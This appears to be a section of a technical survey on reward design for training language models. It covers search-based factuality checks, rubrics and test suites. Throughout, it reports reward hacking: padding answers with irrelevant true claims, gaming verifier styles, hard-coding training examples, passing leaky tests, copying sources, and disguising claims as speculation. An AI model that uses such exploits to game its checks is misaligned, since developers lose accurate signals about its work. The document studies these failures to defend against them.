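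The third term rewards relevance and general quality. The untrained Llama model judges the policy's answer against its own. An early experiment showed why the reward needed this term. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a policy replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about that subject. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about Leon Wildes.

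The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes to check an answer because it works through the sentences and claims mostly one at a time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the average to under five seconds by extracting claims from all the sentences at once, running the searches in parallel and verifying the claims in batches. Their training set had about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds each. The faster version needed 32 H100 processors for extraction and verification alone, as many as the team used to update the policy.

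The team then trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision, % | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
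| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised the share of supported claims by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term further raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. The policy had filled its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at the claim checker's scores would have chosen this run as the best of the five. Adding the relevance judge, which consults no documents, brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by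 1.6 points.

In the last row, the policy produced 44.2 supported claims, up from 29.0 in the run that used precision and relevance. With λ at 0.1, this increase added about 0.04 to the reward. Precision fell by 1.1 points, which lowered the reward by about 0.01. The win rate fell by 8.7 points, which lowered it by slightly less than 0.01 if the training judge agreed with GPT-4o. The policy therefore gained reward by padding its answers, even though the reward included a term against padding.

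Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that optimising for precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers, yet in their precision-only reinforcement learning run the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, since it penalises very short answers. The loss of detail came earlier, when the team fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt before reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5. About 11 points of the headline gain in precision therefore came from fine-tuning, not from training against the reward.

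The team also used DPO to train a model on pairs of answers ranked by VeriScore. It reached 67.8% precision but a win rate of only 37.8%, which the paper presents as a weakness of training on a fixed dataset. Because the pairs were ranked on precision alone, the fairer comparison is with the precision-only run, which had a win rate of 43.5%. The relevance judge seems to account for about two-thirds of the win-rate gap between DPO and the best run.

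The final tests used the original VeriScore software, which runs on different language models from the training version. This guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of one model, but it can't detect a fault in the method itself, and no people checked the answers. Results on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, suggest that some padding survived even in the best run. Supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, while the win rate was 47.1%.

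### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the claim-by-claim score with a single score for the whole answer. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The prompts came from a collection of real conversations that also contained an answer to each prompt. Before training, the team sent each stored answer to Google and saved up to ten web pages, discarding prompts that yielded fewer than three. During training, a program selects the eight saved passages that best match the prompt and the policy's new answer. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer alongside those passages and returns 0 or 1.

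Unlike VeriScore, this reward doesn't penalize a claim that the passages don't mention, even if the policy invented it. Answering "I don't know" also receives the full reward.

This reward penalises long answers that contain a mistake much more heavily. The fifty-claim answer with two errors gets 0 if the verifier detects either one. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of being right, a ten-claim answer would be flawless 60% of the time and a fifty-claim answer 8% of the time. In theory, this reward therefore pushes a policy towards short answers far more strongly than precision does.

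In practice the policy kept most of its useful content. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long-form column gives the share of unsupported claims, averaged over two benchmarks, and the short-form column gives the share of wrong answers on two sets of factual questions. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Long-form hallucination, % | Short-form hallucination, % | AlpacaEval |
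|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Plain judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Both search-based rewards cut hallucination by more than 20 points on long answers, but VeriScore lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore policy shifted towards broad, trivially true statements. The binary reward left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged.

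In biographies, the policy removed mostly unsupported claims. The average answer shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. The team had other models grade these answers against other documents, and the results show no sign that the policy had learned to invent details that nobody could check.

On short questions, much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When the instructions allowed it, the trained model said "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its knowledge.

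The contrast with VeriScore was weaker on a smaller model. For Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 under VeriScore and rose to 43.0 under the binary reward. The VeriScore reward also seems to have been only the share of supported claims, without Meta's relevance judge. It therefore resembles Meta's precision-only run, which GPT-4o also marked down. These results don't show that the binary reward would beat Meta's full formula.

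### Why retrieval was not enough

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a version that kept the retrieval and the verifier but had the verifier rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the answer contained no error. The policy exploited this by writing in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly. The verifier had the same evidence in both versions, so access to documents can't explain why the binary version was harder to exploit.

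How GRPO calculates advantage may explain part of the difference. Suppose all eight answers in a group are free of errors, and the verifier rates seven of them 8 and the most polished one 9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the polished answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. With a yes-or-no verdict, all eight answers tie, so the group doesn't train the policy to favour polish.

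A binary reward wasn't enough by itself either. The team made VeriScore binary with a threshold of 0.5, and the policy's general quality still declined. When they instead rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the policy produced correct statements that were less relevant to the question. Only a binary reward combined with a judgement of the whole answer avoided both problems.

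Even that version needed a strong enough KL penalty. With the penalty's strength β at 0.001, the policy earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without the same problem, so the safe value presumably depends on the model and on how long training lasts. The team's rule was to stop a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the well-preserved scores in the table are a little less surprising.

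A more serious problem is that the comparison with the plain judge changes what the reward measures as well as the evidence available. The plain judge rated the overall quality of an answer from 0 to 10, whereas the binary verifier checked only for factual errors. In one printed example, correcting a factual error raised the plain judge's score by just 0.1, so a policy trained on that score gained little reward from becoming more accurate. Some of the fall from 65.4% to 37.5% would probably have occurred if Qwen3-32B had checked for factual errors from memory, without search. That run would be worth doing, because RewardAgent's factuality check did better with GPT-4o mini's memory than with Google. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from search.

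### A second team gets smaller gains

Luo and colleagues, from Peking University and Microsoft, trained models with both search-based rewards to compare them with their own method. They wrote their own implementations and used different training prompts. Precision and recall here are VeriScore's two measures, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B precision, % | Qwen3-8B recall, % | Llama-3.1-8B precision, % | Llama-3.1-8B recall, % |
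|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Binary reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 70.8 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, neither reward helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised recall by about 13 points but left precision unchanged, so the policy wrote more supported claims without becoming more accurate. Researchers testing a rival method have less reason to tune it carefully, but the gap between these results and the original ones is still large enough to suggest that the original gains depend on details of the training set-up.

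The grading differs as well. On Factory-Hard, the Meta team measured a precision of 22.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Luo and colleagues measured 58.9%. Luo's team had first taught the model to reason before answering, but Meta's fine-tuned version also reasoned first and reached only 26.6%. Much of the difference probably comes from the language models used to run VeriScore, since Luo's team used GPT-5. The two teams' figures therefore aren't comparable, even though they report the same metric on the same benchmark.

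Their own method, calibration-aware generation, uses search only to prepare training data. The model writes out its reasoning, and VeriScore checks the claims in each step. A step is labelled reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it uses only the reliable steps and adds nothing new. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 such examples teaches the model to label its own steps and to leave doubtful material out of its answer.

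Precision on Qwen3-8B rose by more than 10 points and recall fell by about six. The policy never receives a reward for a new answer, so it can't exploit the search, but it could still learn a systematic mistake from the labels. The answers also became much shorter, by 63% on Qwen3-8B. Recall is a limited check on what they lost because it stops rising once an answer reaches the median number of supported claims.

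### Rewarding what an answer should contain

A reward that only counts supported claims doesn't distinguish the facts a reader needs from other facts. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each training question a rubric that lists the required and optional points of a good answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged the two. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to the required points it covers. It can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points, but only if it covers every required one.

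They trained Qwen3-4B with several combinations of rewards. The support reward is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise. The judge compares the answer with a supplied document if there is one and otherwise relies on its own knowledge, so the experiment tests the reward's design, not live search.

| Reward | Fully supported answers, % | Rubric coverage, 0 to 1 | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate, % |
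|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6 |

Training on support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. The effect was stronger in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose answers became much shorter within a few steps. The team had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge, and even with the penalty, the model's coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163.

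The third row adapts Meta's formula to this support reward. It made the answers longer without improving their coverage, presumably because any true sentence counts as detail. The rubric rewards covering the relevant points, but on its own it led the policy to include points whether or not it could support them. The best compromise gave support a weight of 0.5, the rubric 0.4 and a preference judge 0.1. With these weights, an answer with one unsupported sentence still earns credit for the points it covers.

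These results seem to conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose all-or-nothing reward did little harm to general quality. But their verifier penalised only contradictions, while this judge also failed an answer if any sentence lacked clear support. The stricter rule gives a policy a stronger incentive to stay silent. With every reward tested, including the rubric rewards, fewer than 1% of the biographies Qwen3-4B wrote from memory were fully supported.

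Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build a checklist from facts that the model itself has shown it can state. The method, KLCF, was developed at Baidu and does its searching before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
2. A second model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks each one against passages from Wikipedia.
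3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become the checklist for that question.
4. The supported and refuted claims together train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true.

KLCF rewards a policy for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small reward model rates as true. Training with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%. Training on FActScore directly raised it only to 54.8%. On LongWiki, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, the FActScore reward cut recall from 0.661 to 0.532, while KLCF raised it slightly to 0.681.

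The reward needs both halves. With only the truth estimate, the FActScore result reached 69.6%, but LongWiki recall dropped to 0.369. With only the checklist, recall was 0.678, but the FActScore result barely improved. The checklist limits omissions, which precision alone can't do, but it leaves out any fact that the model failed to produce in eight attempts. Only the small reward model scores claims outside the checklist, and it doesn't look anything up while scoring, so that part of the reward isn't grounded.

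### Rubrics that change during training

*DR Tulu* goes a step further and revises the rubric as the policy learns. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write research reports with citations. This policy searches the web and the scientific literature itself. Its reward works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes a first set of criteria, which stays in force throughout.
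2. During training, the policy writes several answers to the question. GPT-4.1 reads them together with the searches behind them and adds new criteria.
3. GPT-4.1 mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights.
4. The program deletes added criteria on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps those that separate the answers most.

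Some of the new criteria reward useful information that appeared in one of the answers. Others have negative weights to penalise faults, including attempts to exploit the reward. For example, a policy can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, and a negative criterion can deduct points for this copying.

This defence is more flexible than a fixed patch. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit in advance, their policy found another within a few more steps. Here GPT-4.1 can write a new criterion at every step, if it recognises the trick. The deletion rule could weaken this protection. Once no answer in a group uses a trick, the criterion against it no longer separates the answers, so the program drops it. The policy could then return to the trick until GPT-4.1 notices it again.

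The search results affect the reward through the rubric. The judge that marks the criteria doesn't check every claim in the report, so it can miss a false date if no criterion mentions it, although a separate reward covers citation quality. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 that OpenAI's Deep Research scored at the time. That gain reflects the whole training recipe, which also rewarded correct formatting and the use of search.

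### The cost of search during training

A benchmark requires checking each answer once, but reinforcement learning may involve checking hundreds of thousands of answers. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the work of checking 50 answers.

| Reward | Searches per answer | Words and word-parts read by the checking models | Seconds, one step at a time | Seconds, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | about 56,000 | 198 | 10.6 |
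| VeriScore | 33 | about 335,000 | 235 | 10.9 |
| KLCF | 0 | about 1,500 | 57 | 2.0 |

Running steps in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of searches or the amount of text to read. The main binary-reward run had about 2,000 training steps, each with 16 prompts and eight answers per prompt, so its verifier scored about 256,000 answers. At VeriScore's rate, scoring them all would have taken more than eight million live searches. Saving the web pages beforehand avoided those live searches, and reading each answer in one pass let the verifier process two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

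The KLCF reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. Preparing the checklists and the small reward model took 20 hours, and the faster steps would save that much time after about 78 steps. A developer can also reuse the checklists in later runs. *DR Tulu* is among the more resource-intensive methods because its policy makes real searches while it writes. Its final run used 27,000 GPU hours, about 200 times as many as the fine-tuning before it.

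Checking against saved evidence uses fewer resources partly because the evidence fixes in advance what the verifier can check. The pages used for the binary reward came from a search for the facts in one existing answer. If a policy answers the same question with different facts, those pages may not cover them, so the verifier can miss a contradiction that a fresh search would find immediately.

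## Rewards checked by computation

A program can check an answer directly, by working out a sum, counting words, running submitted code or inspecting a database that an agent had to change. Unlike a search, it doesn't need somebody to have already written about the subject. The result doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds, and it is normally the same if the program runs again. But each program settles only one narrow question, which the developer has to choose well.

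### What a program can settle

TIR-Judge's word count is easy to check because a program can compute whether a text has "at least 350 words", but code is harder. If the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, a judge that only reads the code has to work out what it would do, while a checker can call the function on [3, 1, 2] and compare the result with 2.

One plausible program for finding the median sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. This is right for every list of odd length, but for [1, 2, 3, 4] the program returns 3 instead of 2.5. If all the tests use lists of odd length, the program earns the full reward despite this error, even though the interpreter runs every test correctly.

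To check an agent that acts on a computer, a program often examines the final state of a database. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one order, the program can compare the database before and after, and confirm that this order is now cancelled and that no other order changed. This catches an agent that writes "your order is cancelled" without cancelling anything. It doesn't show whether the agent first warned the customer about a fee, unless the database records the warning.

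A specification is a complete description of correct behaviour, and developers rarely have one that a program can check in full. A test suite is a sample of the specification, made up of a handful of inputs and the required output for each.

### Accidental errors and fitted ones

Suppose a developer draws test inputs at random from the inputs users would supply. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes one test with probability 0.9 and n tests with probability 0.9ⁿ. The table gives the chance of passing the whole suite.

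| Program | 3 tests | 20 tests | 50 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% of inputs | 73% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Wrong on 1% of inputs | 97% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| Written to fit the known tests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fifty tests almost always catch the program that is wrong on 10% of inputs but usually miss the one that is wrong on 1%. The program in the last row might just store the known inputs and their expected outputs. It would then pass a test suite of any size, even if it were wrong on every other input. Adding tests therefore removes accidental errors sooner than learned ones. A policy can write such a program only if it sees or guesses the tests, which is why Ray warns that a verifier running only visible tests can reward code that doesn't implement the function. Hidden tests, or new ones for each update, would make the results in the last row more like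 the others.

The calculation overestimates how reliable real test suites are, because people don't choose test inputs at random. Someone who wrote three tests of a median function with odd-length lists may well use odd-length lists in the next ten.

The 12% is also the chance that a suite of 20 tests misses the error. If the suite stays the same, a program whose error it misses earns the reward every time the policy writes it. Persistent reward errors like this did a lot of damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, whereas Plesner and colleagues found resampled noise tolerable.

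### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the prompt contains everything the verifier will test. The model reads descriptions of several trains, with details such as the colour of each car, and is told which trains go east and which go west. It has to write a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier runs the rule on the same trains and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one.

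A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on through the list. This output is correct for every train in the prompt but can't be used to classify a new one.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues built another verifier that renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and runs the same output again. A rule about red cars still works, but "Train 0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. In one case GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a general rule but named particular cars, and this kind of shortcut also fails after the renaming.

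They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. In the run that kept the original names, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run that used the renamed trains for its reward, the gap stayed near zero.

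Both verifiers run the model's output as a program, so execution alone did not prevent the hacking. The verifier that prevented it checked something a list of names can't satisfy. Helff and colleagues tracked a stricter score throughout training, so this is direct evidence about exploitation, but it comes from one run per verifier on one kind of task. Renaming also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could list each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and shapes, and that list would pass both checks.

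They also gave 1,000 of these tasks to released models. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 of them, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort on 83, and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several other models never did. Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models known to have been trained this way took no shortcuts either. In a more closely matched pair, Olmo-3-32B took none and Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning, took 13. More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited their judges only on hard prompts.

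### Training against weak tests

The trick of listing the trains works on every problem, but the gaps in ordinary test suites usually differ from one problem to the next. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how gaps of this kind affect training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the thresholds for answering them before seeing the results.

The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, EvalPlus, generated about 105 extra tests for each problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. One group of runs was rewarded with the original tests, and the other with the extra tests instead. Each group had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang then scored all the policies with extra tests on 292 new problems.

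The policies trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on the new problems than those trained on the original tests. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest gap that would count as harmless. The original tests did inflate the training reward by 8.4 points. But among the programs they rewarded, the share that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

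Surprisingly, the share didn't grow. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the update rewarded only suspect code.

Zhang suggests that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. Fresh samples from untrained models support this. On 9 of 11 exercises that repeatedly produced false positives, the untrained models' false positives gave the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The policies also didn't just repeat a single wrong program. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different.

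Runs with two other small models, one from DeepSeek and one from Meta's Llama family, produced a similar share of false positives in similar places. Zhang later trained both models for 800 steps and again found no growth in that share. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to make this result informative, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise more often than not.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes how researchers disagree over whether policies inherit their hacks from the base model or training amplifies them. According to its subtitle, sharing across prompts "both suppresses and amplifies reward hacking", which would help reconcile Zhang with Helff and colleagues. The single habit of listing the trains earns reward everywhere and is easier than finding a rule, whereas forgetting even-length lists earns reward on only one exercise, where a correct program would have earned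 it too. But the experiments also differ in task and model size, and Zhang makes no claim about models above 1.5 billion parameters or about longer programs.

### Finding the weak tests

Zhang could predict where the errors would appear from an audit that took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 answers to each exercise, and Zhang counted the answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the exercises the audit flagged were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The rank correlation between the audit and training results was 0.80.

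This is close to measuring exposure directly, because the policy wrote each program and the weak suite wrongly accepted it. The developer doesn't have to guess the pattern in advance, but does need a stronger suite to compare with, perhaps only for a few exercises. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

The stronger suite's verdicts are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and found that only about 48% were definitely wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required a convention that the exercise never stated, or timed out. The share classified as definitely wrong was 69% under the first version of the classification rules and fell as a person reviewed more cases. Language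 models did much of the coding, analysis and drafting for this single-author paper, so its frozen plans and released logs matter more than usual.

### Repairing them

A developer who finds a weak test suite might ask a language model to write more tests and have a judge approve them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how well this works on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects.

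Rajan first had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong fixes for 49 of the bugs. For 14 of them (29%), at least one wrong fix passed the project's tests. The same happened for 4 out of 16 tasks in R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks of the same kind. These rates are a little less certain than they look, because the evidence that the passing fixes are wrong seems to be only that the model was told to write wrong ones.

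Rajan also found that 134 published model submissions had success rates 14 points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. This suggests that ordinary models benefit from weak tests without being told to look for them. But every submission faced the same 49 tasks, so the number of submissions does little to rule out the possibility that those 14 tasks are just easier.

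For the repair, a language model wrote new tests for 11 of the tasks. A judge read each test and decided by majority vote whether it would block the wrong fix. Rajan then added a step before the judge, in which a program ran every new test against the known correct fix and discarded any that failed.

| How the new tests were approved | Suites counted as repaired, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 |
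| Execution and judge, no second attempts (projected) | 3 |
| Execution and judge, with second attempts | 9 |

Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result in the full procedure, 65 failed on the correct fix. In a check of eight verdicts from the version without execution, the judge had approved six tests that the correct fix failed. One of the six required a function that encodes HTML symbols to decode them. Another passed the same argument twice in one function call, which Python doesn't allow. The judge had described what each test was meant to check, but had not detected that the test couldn't check it.

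The figure of 9 out of 11 still depends partly on the judge's reading of the tests. Running the surviving tests showed that they accept the correct fix, but the judge alone decided whether they reject the wrong one. Running each test against the wrong fix would have settled that too. Rajan trained no policy, so the comparison measures accuracy and doesn't show how much exploitation the repaired suites would prevent.

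Tests that reject correct code are also common in suites written by people. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* both cover. The audit examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit and the 29% figure both show that faulty tests are common, and Rajan presents them as agreeing. But the faults OpenAI counted deny reward to correct answers, and examining problems that models fail is a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass.

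### What a judge can add to the tests

A judge that reads the code may detect an error that the tests miss. In an exploratory part of Zhang's study, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs by the small policies, without running them, to separate wrong programs that had passed the weak tests from correct ones. GPT-5.6 had an AUROC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

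The results were much worse on programs written by stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another frontier model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each judged their own programs and the other's. Every AUROC fell between 0.59 and 0.64, and it made little difference whose programs a model was judging. A judge may therefore be a good supplement to weak tests only while it is much more capable than the policy, but two judges on short exercises are limited evidence for a general rule.

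*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier projects supplemented their instruction-checking programs with a reward model or a judge, which also requires extra memory and computation throughout training.

### Choosing or writing a reward for each task

A developer with many kinds of prompt needs a checker for some and a reward model for others. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, automated the choice. Their system starts with one general reward model and builds a library of reward tools as training prompts arrive:

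1. An agent based on GPT-5 reads the prompt, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any tool in the library suits them.
2. If one does, the agent selects it, and its output becomes the reward.
3. If none does, the agent either downloads a specialised reward model from Hugging Face or writes a Python program, such as one that extracts a final number and compares it with the reference.
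4. The system checks the new tool and adds it to the library.

The agent wrote 118 programs, and 112 of them ran. Each program was tested on one small made-up example and passed if it returned a number without crashing, even if the number was wrong. Rajan's experience suggests that a better test would check whether each program gives a reference answer a high score and an altered copy of it a low one. RLAR's data would have allowed this, since every prompt came with a reference answer.

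Feng and colleagues trained two policies for 80 steps with RLAR and with several alternatives. The table gives average scores on mathematics, code, translation and chat benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best of three fixed reward models | 31.7 | 35.1 |
| Fixed judge (SkyCritic) | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
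| Rewards chosen by hand for each subject | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR did clearly better than the fixed reward models, but its lead over GPT-5 as a judge is under two points for either policy. Differences of that size mean little here, because something other than the choice of reward must have been affecting these runs. The hand-chosen rewards trained Llama to give the exact right number, yet its score on a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, which tests the same thing, fell from 60.5% to 42.4%.

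Computation also played a smaller part in RLAR than its design suggests. Reward models handled 96.4% of the scoring calls, and about half of the training prompts listed in the paper are mathematics or code, so reward models presumably scored most of those answers too. But when Feng and colleagues removed the agent's ability to write programs, scores on arithmetic and coding fell noticeably, so the few calls that used programs may have mattered.

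The experiment measured task performance and did not track exploitation during training, but Feng and colleagues report two signs of hacking in the finished policies. With each of the three fixed reward models, Qwen's arithmetic score fell to zero because the policy put every answer in the layout that a different benchmark required. This is a failure to follow instructions, but the numbers themselves may have been right. Qwen's answers also grew by 37% on average with GPT-5 as the judge and shrank by 7% with RLAR. Without a trusted score for the same answers at several points in training, it is hard to tell how much of the extra length was padding.

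### Giving a judge the final state

RLAR uses either a program or a model for each answer. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, which gives a program's findings to a judge. Language models wrote the system's 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, each of which has its own database and a set of tools that an agent can call.

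After the agent finishes a task, a program written for that task compares the database before and after and extracts the relevant changes. GPT-5 then reads these changes and the record of what the agent did. The reward is 1 if GPT-5 judges the task completed, 0.1 if partly completed and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with this reward, with one from a judge that saw only the agent's record, or with one from the program alone. They tested all the models on three outside tool-use benchmarks.

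| Policy | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Judge alone | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| 4B | Program alone | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Both | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8B | Judge alone | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| 8B | Program alone | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| 8B | Both | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B | Judge alone | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| 14B | Program alone | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
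| 14B | Both | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

The combination came first or tied for first in all nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues write that the program alone improved on the judge alone, but it did so in only three of the nine. They attribute the program's weakness to faults in the simulated services. In a sample of 100, reviewing models found bugs in about 80% of the services, and these bugs made 12% to 14% of tasks impossible to finish. If a tool crashes, the database may not change as expected, and a program that checks only the database can't distinguish a broken service from a failed agent. A judge has access to the error message in the record. The combined reward's advantage may also come partly from giving partial credit, which the program alone did not.

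These are again measurements of performance. The improvement on outside benchmarks is some reassurance, because a policy that had mainly learned to fool its judge would probably not have improved there. But Wang and colleagues did not count how often the judge accepted unfinished tasks as training went on.

Three models each judged 100 records five times to test the judge's consistency. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, and its reward changed between readings for 9.2% of the records. But a judge with a blind spot would also be consistent, and the combined design could still have one. Even if the program finds that the order is still open, the judge makes the final decision after also reading the agent's account of what it did.

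## How policies exploit verifiers that use tools

A judge with tools reaches a verdict in four stages. It chooses what to check, runs a search or a program, reads the result, and turns its findings into a score. A policy can earn undeserved reward by exploiting a repeatable error at any one stage. Even if the tool always returns the right output, the judge can still make errors at the other three stages.

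### Choosing what to check

A claim checker can catch a false claim only if it extracts that claim. The extractors described earlier skip opinions, advice and speculation, so a policy could gain by rewording a doubtful claim as speculation. Reading the whole answer at once, as Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier did, closes this gap in principle, but their results don't show that it stops this rewording.

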